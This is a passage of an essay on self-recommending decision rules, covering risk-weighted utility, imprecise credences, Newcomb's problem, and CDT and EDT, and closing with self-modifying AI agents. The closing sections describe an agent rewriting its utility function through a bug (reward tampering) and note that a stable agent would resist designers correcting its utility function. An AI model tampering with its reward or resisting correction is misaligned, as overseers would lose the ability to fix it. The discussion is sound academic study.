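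The effect is stronger in the tennis bet. An agent with a credence of 1/3 and the same risk function accepts any price below £1.11, since (1/3)² × 10 is about 1.11. But before she knows the price, her chance of getting such an offer and also winning is only 1/27, which her risk function reduces to 1/729. By her own rule, her policy is worth about −£0.07, so she would do better to let someone who never bets decide for her, which is worth £0.

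### How widespread is the failure?

Each of these examples uses a particular set of problems, and Pettigrew himself objected to exploitability arguments because a rule might make up for a bad result elsewhere. His lecture includes such a case. An agent with the risk function r(x) = x³ thinks Paolini equally likely to win or lose, and declines any bet on the match that costs £1 and pays £3. If someone offers her one such bet on each result, she misses out on a sure profit of £1. But suppose she thinks she is just as likely to be offered two bets on Paolini winning. Accepting every bet would then give her a one-in-four chance of losing £2. By her own rule, accepting is worth about −£0.69 and declining is worth nothing, so she approves of her policy despite the missed profit.

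To meet this worry, Pettigrew lets the agent be uncertain about a much wider range of problems. In the 2023 draft, she will choose between two options in a world that can be one of two ways. All four utilities lie between 0 and 1, and every combination is equally likely. For an agent who gives the first state a credence of 0.3, he computed which risk functions of the form r(x) = xᵏ the rule ranks above the one she has:

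| Her exponent k | Her attitude to risk | Exponents that rank above her own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk-seeking | Between 0.5 and 1.1 |
| 0.7 | Risk-seeking | Between 0.7 and 1.03 |
| 1 | Neutral (expected utility) | None |
| 1.5 | Risk-averse | Between 1.05 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Risk-averse | Between 1.2 and 2 |

In these results, every agent who isn't neutral would rather have a milder attitude to risk. The two risk-seeking agents would prefer expected utility to their own rule, but the two risk-averse agents would not. The rule doesn't always favour attitudes closer to neutrality, though. Pettigrew finds cases in which an exponent of 2.1 beats an exponent of 2 when the agent expects a bet at an unknown price and some prices are more likely than others.

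The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with nine different credences, fifteen exponents from 0.5 to 2 and twenty-five ways of spreading credence over the possible utilities. In every combination, the rule fails to recommend itself. Pettigrew and colleagues call these results suggestive and have no general theorem. No theorem could cover every distribution of credence over problems, because an agent who is sure which problem she will face always approves of the option her rule picks in it.

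A defender of risk-weighted utility could also question how the agent learns. The results assume that her credences about the world stay the same when she finds out which problem she faces, since the problem is no evidence about the world. If she updated differently, she might carry out the policy she preferred at the start. But she would then have to change her mind about Paolini's chances because of the price of a bet, even though she regards that price as irrelevant to them. Pettigrew and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, and it is hard to see why anyone would accept it except to save the rule.

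### Rules for imprecise credences

Some philosophers think an agent's evidence may be too limited to justify an exact credence. They represent her beliefs by a set of credence functions, which might assign rain every value from 0.2 to 0.6. There are several rules for choosing with such a set.

Γ-Maximin tells her to work out each option's lowest expected utility across the set and pick the option for which this is highest. It fits a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In the version that Pettigrew and colleagues use, someone will draw one ball and the agent will face one of two problems:

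| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, option E | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First problem, option F | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1 |
| Second problem, option G | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| Second problem, option H | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Γ-Maximin picks E and H, whose expected values don't depend on the unknown proportions. Suppose she is equally likely to face either problem. Whatever colour comes up, the policy of choosing E and H then gives her an average of £5, while choosing F and G gives her £6. The uncertainty that made F and G look bad separately cancels out when she considers them together. Applied to policies, Γ-Maximin therefore forbids choosing E and H, the only policy its followers could carry out.

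Other rules permit several options at once, so a follower might carry out any of several policies. Pettigrew's lecture distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the test to deal with this:

- A rule is strongly self-recommending if it permits every policy that its followers might carry out. An agent who uses it would be happy to let any other follower choose for her.
- It is weakly self-undermining if it forbids at least one of those policies.
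- It is strongly self-undermining if it forbids all of them.

Expected utility is strongly self-recommending. Risk-weighted utility and Γ-Maximin can be strongly self-undermining.

Two more permissive rules, E-Admissibility and Maximality, fall in between. E-Admissibility permits an option if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one credence function in the set. Maximality forbids an option only if some single alternative is better according to every function in the set. The two rules agree when there are only two options.

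Suppose the agent's credence that Paolini will win runs from 0.2 to 0.6. Both rules tell her to accept the £10 bet below £2 and decline it above £6. In between, they permit either choice. Consider three ways of using this freedom:

1. She accepts if the price is below £4. This is what she would do if she maximized expected utility with a credence of 0.4, and both rules permit it.
2. She declines between £2 and £4 but accepts between £4 and £6. Whatever her credence, this is worth £0.40 less than the first policy, because it buys the same bet at higher prices.
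3. She tosses a coin whenever the price is between £2 and £6. This is worth £0.20 less than the first policy, again whatever her credence.

Both rules forbid the second and third policies, although they would permit each choice in those policies when she came to make it. For a credence range of width d, tossing a coin costs her 5d²/4 pounds compared with using the midpoint, so the loss grows quickly as her credences become less precise. *More on self-recommending decision theories*, another of Pettigrew's 2022 posts, reports a similar pattern in calculations for a different imprecise rule.

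Pettigrew judged these rules more harshly in the 2023 draft, where he wrote that neither is self-recommending. Of the six imprecise rules he tested, only maximizing expected utility at the midpoint passed for every range. But he assumed that something unrelated to the problem, much like the coin, would settle which permitted option the agent took. In the 2025 paper, the agent can choose a whole policy, and Pettigrew and colleagues now say that E-Admissibility and Maximality "never straightforwardly undermine themselves".

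She still has to coordinate her choices. If the problem she faces is independent of the world under every credence function in her set, E-Admissibility permits only policies that maximize expected utility for one of those functions. Maximality is as strict only under further conditions, such as having precise credences spread over a wide range of problems. In the urn example, if the first problem has a 10% chance of coming up instead of 50%, Maximality permits every policy.

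This makes it less clear what imprecise credences are for. An agent who has to act as if she had one precise credence behaves just like someone who thinks the evidence permits several credences and has adopted one of them. Pettigrew and colleagues reply on behalf of E-Admissibility that her attitudes still differ, because she regards some options as neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. They also acknowledge that the demand for coordination may seem strange, since she will face only one of the problems. Given the prices in the tennis example, the demand seems reasonable to me when she chooses in advance. It is less obvious why an agent who has made no plan and has been offered the bet at £5 should care what she would have done at £3.

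### Why maximin passes

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, uses no credences. On Pettigrew's pair of weather bets, its followers gain less than they could have been sure of gaining, yet the rule recommends itself when the agent will face only one problem. *Self-recommending decision theories* proves this by considering the problem in which maximin's followers might get their lowest utility of all, m. No option in that problem has a worst outcome above m, or maximin would have picked it. Any other rule must also pick an option there, so its lowest utility is no higher than m, and no rule is better by maximin's standard.

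This result is only weak support for maximin. If the agent might face a problem in which every option could leave her with the lowest possible utility, then every rule has the same worst outcome, so maximin recommends itself only in the sense that it permits every rule. Any rule that excludes little passes easily, so Pettigrew finds it more notable that expected utility passes, since it usually permits only one option.

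He also tests a stricter version of maximin, which forbids any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some, and it passes too. If a rival rule did at least as well in every state and better in one, it would have to pick an option in that state's problem that the stricter version requires the agent to prefer. The same argument works for the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

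The *John Locke Lectures* announcement from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (2025) therefore overstates the result when it describes an objection to every theory except expected utility. Pettigrew's handout for the same lecture lists maximin and the Hurwicz criterion as strongly self-recommending in some cases, so other arguments are needed to rule them out. The blog post mentions one such argument, that maximin ranks a sure £1 above a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p.

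### When the choice of rule changes the problem

The proof for expected utility requires the weights on problems and worlds to be the same for every policy, but a predictor can make them depend on the policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the chooser sees. But a policy of taking both makes her very likely to see an empty box, so she can make the best choice in each problem and still do badly overall.

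The programme therefore doesn't help anyone choose between CDT and EDT, because the proof applies only where the two rules give the same advice. In 2023, Pettigrew left whether either rule is self-undermining to future work. In the May 2025 lecture, he raised the worry that all our theories of rational choice undermine themselves when acts and states are dependent, and the handout lists no reply.

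In a paper from October 2025, Pettigrew and colleagues note that a causal theorist who recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem will also recommend paying for a pill that turns the agent into a one-boxer, if she can take it before the prediction. They explain that the pill causes her to face a better problem later. They then suggest requiring self-recommendation only when the agent's choice of policy neither influences nor gives evidence about the problems she will face or the value of her options in them.

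That limit is reasonable, because an agent who would be rewarded for using a different rule has a reason to switch that is unrelated to how well her own rule chooses. But it doesn't settle whether the worry is correct. Meacham's examples show that CDT can recommend itself in Newcomb's problem if the predictor finished before the agent was born, so the most that could be true is that every rule fails in some cases of dependence. If so, the test could not be used in those cases to eliminate rules one by one, as Pettigrew uses it elsewhere, because it would eliminate all of them.

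## Is a rule refuted if it advises against its own use?

Risk-weighted utility can forbid its own use when an agent doesn't know which problem she will face. CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer to someone the predictor has not yet examined. Neither result directly shows that the rule gives bad advice about ordinary choices. Showing that requires a further argument, such as the one Pettigrew gives in his 2023 draft.

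### Pettigrew's argument

He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose a decision rule is correct, so that it permits exactly the options that are rationally permissible for the agent.
2. The rule is self-undermining, so it classes its own use as impermissible.
3. Using the rule is therefore impermissible.
4. But using a correct rule can never be impermissible.
5. So the rule is not correct after all.

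The first two lines only define "correct" and "self-undermining", so the argument depends on line 4. Pettigrew thinks that using a rule with the right verdicts obviously could not be irrational. He considers one exception, a rule too complicated for a person to apply. He sets it aside by assuming that the agent always picks an option her rule permits, so his conclusion is about ideal agents.

Pettigrew also claims an advantage over money-pump arguments. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will choose B over A, then pay to swap B for C, then pay again to swap C for A. She could have had A at the start for nothing. Some philosophers reply that a different "timeslice" of the person makes each choice, and that no slice is irrational merely because the series loses money. Pettigrew says he can ignore this reply because his agent faces only one decision problem. But the agent still evaluates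 the rule at one time and uses it at another, so a believer in timeslices could say that neither slice is irrational. Pettigrew has to answer that the rule is at fault, not any slice, and that answer again depends on line 4.

An agent can use a rule in two ways. She may pick options that it permits, and if the rule is correct, each of those picks is permissible by definition. Or she may settle in advance that the rule will govern her later choices. Settling this is a separate act with its own effects, and the rule's being correct about the later choices doesn't guarantee that this act is permissible.

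Suppose a billionaire with a brain scanner offers $1,000,000 to anyone who spends the morning choosing by coin toss instead of by the correct decision rule, whichever rule that is. No decision the agent faces before noon makes a difference of more than $50. If the correct rule gives any weight to money, it recommends accepting the offer, and so recommends against its own use until noon. This is good advice however skilled she is at applying the rule, and it gives her no reason to think that the rule is wrong.

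If line 4 held without restriction, such an offer would refute every rule that gives weight to money. Pettigrew's test excludes the offer, because he defines the utility of using a rule as the utility of whatever option the rule picks. With that restriction, line 4 is much more plausible, because a rule that forbids its own use can do so only on the basis of the options it picks. In Pettigrew's example, the agent valued her own policy at 4.875 and another at 5.125, and the difference came from the options the policies pick, not from a billionaire's offer.

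She could still reply that a plan differs from an act. Before she knows which problem she will face, her rule forbids the plan of choosing A in the first and C in the second. Once she faces the first problem, it permits A. These verdicts don't strictly contradict each other. But her values have not changed, and she has learned nothing about how the world is, so she needs to explain why A has become the better choice. Pettigrew's argument is not a proof here, but it leaves her with a serious difficulty.

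### A standard is not a procedure

The usual reply to arguments like Pettigrew's comes from moral philosophy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed "self-effacing" theories, which imply that people should believe some other theory instead. Consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences, might be self-effacing. People who tried to work out the consequences of every act would take too long and make mistakes, and their friends might stop trusting their promises. The theory could then recommend that they follow simpler rules. Parfit denied that this would make it false. A theory can set the standard for right acts without being the best guide to have in mind when acting.

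He made a similar point about rationality, with a story based on an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Since he no longer responds to threats, the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is not.

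A causal theorist can treat CDT in the same way, as a standard for rational acts that sometimes recommends acquiring other habits of choice. Whether this works for an ideal agent depends on why the rule recommends against its own use. An ideal agent calculates without difficulty, so Pettigrew is right that she can't use the difficulty of applying a rule as an excuse. But other people may still react to the rule she follows. The man with the safe reasons perfectly well before he takes the drug, and the robber's threat depends on his doing so.

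Newcomb's predictor also responds to what kind of chooser someone is, so Parfit's reply can defend CDT when it recommends becoming a one-boxer before the prediction. The reply cannot defend risk-weighted utility in Pettigrew's examples, where nobody reacts to the agent's rule. It also doesn't cover Maher's ticket example, where the vendor charges the same price whatever rule the chooser follows, and CDT still advises in advance against a purchase that it will later recommend.

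### When a predictor rewards irrationality

Gibbard and Harper gave a version of this reply when they discussed the wealth of one-boxers. If someone predicts behaviour well and rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. It can then be rational to become irrational, if one can do so in time, just as it was rational to take the drug.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone chooses and the choice does not cause it to be there. He says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group:

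| | Found the million | Found the box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

The argument from wealth relies on average winnings, which are $979,000 higher for one-boxers than for two-boxers. Lewis replies by comparing people who found the same thing in the opaque box, and in each such group the two-boxers have $1,000 more.

 

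*Riches and Rationality* presents the disagreement as a dialogue. Chloe, who took both boxes, complains that comparing her winnings with Erica's is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. Erica is unmoved, so Chloe reminds her of an earlier game with transparent boxes, in which followers of EDT also leave poor.

Lewis did not think that his reply defeated the argument from wealth. He asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and he concluded with regret that they need not. To show why, he imagined a predictor who changes sides and puts in the million if and only if he expects the choice that EDT forbids. As before, EDT favours one box if the chooser's credence in the million is more than 0.001 higher given that choice. There are three possibilities:

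| Suppose EDT favours | The predictor then rewards | Her credence in the million is about | So EDT really favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | One box | 1 given one box, 0 given both | One box |
| One box | Both boxes | 0 given one box, 1 given both | Both boxes |
| Neither | Neither | 0 given either choice | Both boxes |

Each supposition contradicts itself, so nobody could face this problem. If an agent expects only one choice to come with a large enough reward, EDT already counts that choice as rational. One-boxers can therefore keep treating their wealth as a sign of rationality, and two-boxers can keep denying that it is one, which Lewis called a standoff.

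Meacham finds the reply about rewarded irrationality unsatisfying for a related reason. The reply shows that CDT is consistent, which is no surprise, since any rule classes the acts it forbids as irrational. One-boxers have no reason to accept CDT's label. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from wealth does not resolve the debate, and names Lewis and the philosopher Terry Horgan as supporters.

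According to Meacham, the argument works against a rule when the rule's ideal followers can expect beforehand that one act would generally leave them richer, yet choose another act when the time comes. Followers of EDT are in this position before they look into the transparent boxes. If they had always known what the boxes held, they would never have expected one-boxing to make them rich, and their poverty would be no objection to EDT.

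The argument from wealth is also separate from the test of self-recommendation. If the predictor finished before the chooser was born, CDT recommends itself, and its followers still end up poor. The causal theorist then has to claim that one-boxers are irrational, which is the point in dispute. If the predictor has not yet acted, CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer, and one-boxers agree with that advice. The two sides disagree only about whether the later choice of one box is irrational. The reply is therefore easier to defend as an answer to Pettigrew than as an answer to the argument from wealth.

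### An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum

In a long exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel and Rob Bensinger argued about whether CDT's failure to endorse itself counts against it. The exchange took place in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2019), where Shlegeris took questions about his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. It began with a question about MIRI's work on decision theory.

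Garfinkel distinguished two things that people call CDT: a claim about which decisions are rational and a procedure for making decisions. He saw no inconsistency in accepting the claim while advising agents not to use the procedure, and he compared this to believing in utilitarianism without recommending utilitarian calculation. He said that one needs a further assumption to infer that the claim is false, which he called "No Self-Effacement": if agents should not use a procedure, the matching claim about rationality is not true. This assumption is close to line 4 of the argument Pettigrew gave a few years later.

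Bensinger thought that CDT's recommendation to adopt a different rule counted against it, and that the replacement would be an ugly patchwork. His main objection, though, was that followers of CDT get less utility than followers of functional decision theory (FDT), a rule associated with MIRI that recommends taking only one box even when both are transparent.

Garfinkel replied that No Self-Effacement conflicts with "Don't Make Things Worse", the principle that it is irrational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. His example adapts a case called Bomb. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he expects the agent to open it, and a bomb if he expects her not to. He errs about once in a trillion predictions. The agent sees a bomb. She will die horribly if she opens the box and live a long and healthy life if she leaves.

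Garfinkel found it deeply irrational to open the box, but thought it could be rational for the agent, before the prediction, to take a pill that turns her into someone who would open it. The pill makes the million almost certain, so on these figures it is worth taking unless she values her life at more than about a million trillion dollars. He concluded that a rational agent can commit herself to acting irrationally later.

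Bensinger answered that a general policy of not making things worse itself makes things worse. He also quoted Abram Demski, who compared an agent complaining about the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at overwhelmingly good odds, loses, and then calls the bet unwise. The comparison supports taking the pill, but it is less convincing about opening the box, because the gambler has already lost and has nothing left to decide, while the agent can still walk away from the bomb.

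Another participant, ESRogs, questioned whether Garfinkel's intuition was about single decisions. ESRogs thought it sounded just as natural to say that a rational *person* would not do something that definitely makes things worse, and the rule that CDT recommends adopting would produce people who sometimes do. Garfinkel replied that he felt the intuition strongly about decisions and hardly at all about policies, and that he did not know how to settle the question except by appeal to intuition.

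Garfinkel seems right that CDT's advice against its own use does not refute it without a further premise. His example gives a reason to reject that premise when a predictor is involved. But he granted that the advice was some intuitive evidence against CDT, and the remaining dispute was over how much weight to give that evidence.

He also questioned Bensinger's main complaint. CDT and its rivals calculate expected utility differently, so "gets less utility" is ambiguous. If the comparison uses a non-causal measure, it assumes that CDT is wrong about which measure matters. Bensinger proposed comparing agents' actual average utility instead. Garfinkel objected that getting lucky on bad gambles does not make someone's choices rational. Averaging over many agents would remove most of the luck, but it would not answer Chloe's complaint that some agents had more money in front of them.

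### Judging a rule by its own standard

Judging each rule by its own measure of success is fair to the rule, but it makes passing the test uninformative. Expected utility and maximin both pass in Pettigrew's single-decision cases, although they give conflicting advice about many risky choices. A rule that picks the alphabetically first option would also pass against most rivals if we named it the Alphabetical Rule, because its name would come before most of theirs.

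Permissive rules pass the test even more easily, but not all of them do. In Pettigrew's 2023 draft, a permissive rule for imprecise credences called Global Dominance fails, while the much stricter rule of maximizing expected utility passes.

Lewis had met the same difficulty in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), where he asked which methods of learning from evidence recommend themselves. He called a method "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He applied the idea to a family of methods devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose an urn holds balls of two colours, and w of the n balls drawn so far are white. Carnap's methods give the next ball a probability of being white equal to

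(w + λ/2) ÷ (n + λ)

where λ controls how slowly the method responds to evidence. After three white balls in three draws, the method with λ = 2 gives a probability of 0.8. The method with λ = 0 gives a probability of 1, which is absurdly confident after three draws. On Lewis's original assumptions, only one method in the family is immodest, and sometimes it is the one with λ = 0. If estimates of accuracy instead ignore possibilities that the evidence has already ruled out, every method in the family is immodest, and the test does not distinguish between them at all.

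Lewis wrote that immodesty is "too easy to come by" to be a good reason to trust a method, but he thought that a lack of it was a reason for distrust. Anyone who trusts a method that estimates a rival to be more accurate should follow that estimate and trust the rival instead.

That reasoning carries over to decision rules only in part. An estimate of accuracy concerns only how well a method does its job, but a decision rule can recommend another rule for other reasons. If Lewis's consumer magazine recommends a rival because the rival's reviews are better, readers should doubt its other reviews. They have no reason to doubt its toaster reviews if it recommends the rival because each copy this month comes with a £50 voucher. CDT's advice to become a one-boxer before the prediction is like the voucher case, because the predictor rewards one-boxers. No such reward is involved when risk-weighted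 utility ranks a milder attitude to risk above the agent's own.

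## What would an agent that can rewrite itself become?

CDT may recommend that a person become a one-boxer without giving her a way to do it. She can resolve in the morning to leave the thousand dollars behind and still take it when she sees the boxes. A computer program that can edit its own code can follow the recommendation more directly, by replacing the rule that will determine its later choices. Self-recommendation therefore has practical consequences for such an agent, because it will switch rules if its current rule ranks another one higher.

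### An agent that chooses its next policy

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this kind of agent without any predictors. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also names the policy that will make its next choice. If it names its present policy, it stays the same. The agent then receives an observation. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, the most total discounted utility it can expect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

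What the agent does with this power depends on how it evaluates the future. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug in it. The program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

If the program scores each future by the utility function it will have by then, it will use the bug, since it will then get a perfect score without winning a game. If it assumes that its present policy will keep choosing the moves however it changes its code, it will be indifferent between using the bug and leaving it alone, so it may ruin itself by accident. If it predicts that the new policy will choose the moves, and judges those moves by its present utility function, it will leave the bug alone, because a version of itself that gives any result a perfect score would play bad chess.

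Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem about agents with this kind of foresight. The value of taking action A and installing policy N is

Value(A, N) = expected utility of this step + γ × expected value of what N will go on to do

where the present utility function supplies both terms. Suppose N would choose badly after some observation that might come next. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so installing N lowers the second term. An agent that starts with an optimal policy will therefore never install N. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to reach the same choices faster, or adopting a policy that would act badly only in situations it will never reach.

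The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent foresees how each new policy would choose.
- It judges the results by its present utility function.
- Its first policy is optimal by that standard.
- Neither its utilities nor the observations it expects depend on how it has rewritten itself.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such an agent performs well by its original utility function. The result resembles Pettigrew's proof that expected utility recommends itself when choices give no evidence about the world. Everitt and colleagues' result is not entirely reassuring, because the agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function.

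### When small mistakes grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent never makes a mistake. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give up this assumption. Their agent may choose an option that is worth less than the best one, as long as the shortfall is no larger than a small amount ε. If it cannot rewrite itself, its shortfall stays within ε. If it can, the value it expects to lose from step t onward can be as large as

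ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹

until the loss reaches everything it could have gained.

Discounting explains the growth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a change to the agent's code would make it lose everything from 66 steps ahead onward. Discounted to the present, that loss is only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096. An agent that overlooks differences of 0.01 might make the change, and 66 steps later it would lose all 10 units then available.

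If an agent chooses perfectly by its own standards but has slightly wrong credences, utilities or discounting, it will lose something. Rewriting itself doesn't make the loss grow, because each version installs a successor that does well by the same slightly wrong standards.

Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that every such agent would decay this badly. They also point out that an agent that really cares so little about the distant future loses almost nothing by its own standard. The decay matters more to designers who care about the distant future themselves and added discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

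Both papers assume that rewriting has no effect of its own on what the agent observes. A predictor who reads code breaks this assumption, because the agent's installed policy may affect whether the opaque box is full. An agent facing such a predictor can therefore have a reason to rewrite itself even if it foresees its later choices perfectly and judges them by its present values.

### A scan at one o'clock and a scan at eleven

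Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon, before it faces Newcomb's problem that afternoon. At one o'clock, a predictor who is right 99% of the time will scan the agent's code and decide whether to put $1 million in the opaque box. Becoming a one-boxer at noon would probably cause the million to be there, so CDT recommends the change. It values becoming a one-boxer at $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer at $11,000.

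Now suppose the predictor scanned the code at eleven instead. Nothing the agent does at noon can alter that scan, so remaining a two-boxer is worth $1,000 more, as in the ordinary problem, and CDT recommends no change. Even if the predictor foresaw at eleven exactly what the agent would do at noon, and the agent knows this, CDT gives the connection no weight.

An agent that expects to play both games can write a program that treats them differently. If it is 50% confident that the predictor who scanned at eleven put in the million, its options at noon have these causal values:

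| Program installed at noon | Game with the eleven o'clock scan | Game with the one o'clock scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-box in both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $512,000 |
| One-box in both | $500,000 | $990,000 | $1,490,000 |
| Two-box after the early scan, one-box after the late one | $501,000 | $990,000 | $1,491,000 |

Even after deciding to become a one-boxer, the agent will include the exception for early scans unless writing it costs more than $1,000, which is what the exception is worth by the causal formula.

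The agent may not know whether the predictor scans it before or after noon. If its credence in a scan after noon is s, becoming a one-boxer has an expected gain of s × $979,000 and an expected loss of (1 − s) × $1,000, so the change is worth making if s is above about 0.1%. An agent that can't tell early scans from late ones will one-box in nearly all such cases, even though it ignores early scans in principle.

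*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a post that introduces MIRI's work on decision theory, claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would rewrite itself "in short order" to stop using it. This is plausible if the agent expects to meet predictors, but the replacement keeps much of CDT. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude that CDT at time t recommends becoming an agent that will always do whatever a causal evaluation made at t would have ranked best. The new agent accounts for predictions that its code causes after the rewrite but ignores correlations that arose earlier. The website Arbital calls this agent "Son of CDT".

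Soares and Fallenstein show the same change of advice in a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will then cooperate too and the agent will get 2 instead of 1.

If the agent misses this chance and gets another just after the copying, CDT recommends no change. The agent can no longer influence its copy, and defecting gains it 1 whatever the copy does. Its values haven't changed, but it now evaluates causal effects from a later time.

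This account of the successor assumes that predictors respond only to what the agent would do. If they also respond to how it chooses, what a CDT agent would become depends on which predictors it expects to meet. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a predictor who fills the box only for agents that one-box because they choose the alphabetically first option. A CDT agent that expected to meet this predictor at one o'clock would rewrite itself at noon to choose alphabetically, at least in that game.

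### Would the successor keep itself?

An agent that uses CDT would not keep it, because CDT's recommendation changes over time. At noon, the one o'clock scan is still in the future, so CDT favors one-boxing, which helps bring about the million. By three o'clock the scan is over, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Arbital's introduction illustrates this conflict with an agent that cannot change its rule but can hire help. Before the predictor arrives, the agent pays an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes the thousand dollars. After the prediction, it would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away.

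The successor avoids this conflict because it keeps evaluating its options as of noon. Suppose that at three o'clock, before it chooses its boxes, it has a chance to turn back into a CDT agent. It judges a policy of turning back by the causal evaluation made at noon. That policy leads to two-boxing, which the one o'clock predictor would probably have foreseen, so the policy is worth about $11,000 and the successor doesn't turn back.

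The successor already follows the policy that the noon evaluation ranked highest, so no later change can look better to it by that standard. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski says a design "tiles" if it persists in this way when an agent can modify itself. Agents that the successor creates will inherit its cut-off. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, they will all care whether a predictor's knowledge of them comes causally after the original CDT agent first wrote the new code.

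This stability is a weak reason to favor a rule. Suppose two CDT agents have the same beliefs and values, but one first gets the chance to rewrite itself at ten o'clock and the other at noon. A predictor scans both at eleven, and both choose in the afternoon. The first agent takes one box and can expect $990,000, while the second takes both and can expect $11,000. Each approves of its own rule and would refuse to adopt the other's. They choose differently only because they gained access to their own code at different times, which is an odd thing for a rational choice to depend on.

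A defender of CDT can say that the time matters because it determines what each agent could influence. That explains why the agents made different changes, but it is a less convincing reason for the second agent to keep using noon as its cut-off for the rest of its existence. By three o'clock it can't influence either the eleven o'clock scan or the one o'clock scan, so an agent applying CDT then would two-box in both games.

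### Retro Blackmail

The successor does well against every predictor who examines it after the rewrite, and an agent could rewrite itself as soon as it starts running. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this does not make the successor good enough, because other people may be able to use the agent's original code against it later.

The argument starts from a case of blackmail. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent's behavior from its code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the agent can stop it only by sending him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

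After the release, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. But if the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it can become an agent that refuses to pay. The researcher will then see that it would refuse, and he won't release the virus. CDT recommends this change, just as it recommends becoming a one-boxer before a scan.

In *Retro Blackmail*, the order of events is different:

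1. The researcher obtains a copy of the agent's original code.
2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will rewrite itself and whether it will end up paying. He releases the virus only if he is confident that it will pay.
4. If the virus is out, the agent pays or refuses.

At the second step, the agent asks what becoming a refuser would cause. The researcher will rely on his copy of the original code, which the agent can't change. If q is the agent's credence that he will release the virus, it expects to lose q × $100 million by remaining a payer and q × $150 million by becoming a refuser. For any q above zero, CDT recommends remaining a payer. The researcher can follow this reasoning in the code, so he releases the virus and collects the money.

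Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent certain of the blackmail would pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser, since by the causal formula the change would cost it $50 million. Rewriting itself sooner would not help. Nothing the agent does after it is switched on changes its original code, so even a successor created in the first second would pay the blackmailer.

They contrast this agent with one that regards its own reasoning and the researcher's prediction of it as two runs of the same program. That agent would conclude that if it decides to become a refuser, its original code must lead to that decision, and the researcher will see this. It would therefore become a refuser, and the researcher would leave it alone.

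The researcher acts after the agent rewrites itself, so the result depends on which version of the code he relies on, not on when he acts. The threat would also fail if he were likely enough to look at the agent's current code. Suppose the agent is sure that the researcher will release the virus if he expects payment, and that he will expect payment if he relies on the old code. Becoming a refuser is then worthwhile if the chance that he checks the current code is above one third. An agent that became a refuser would want to publish its new code, and the researcher would want to avoid reading it. Retro Blackmail therefore requires an agent that cannot show the researcher its new code. This requirement narrows the problem, but it isn't far-fetched.

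### The same difficulty for EDT

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons, but they do not work through an example. Another case in their report, *Evidential Blackmail*, can serve as one.

An agent has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this but does not reveal which case the agent is in.

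When an EDT agent gets the message, it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, for a loss of $100 million, and that refusing would mean there is one, for a loss of $150 million. It pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, however, EDT evaluates the two policies very differently:

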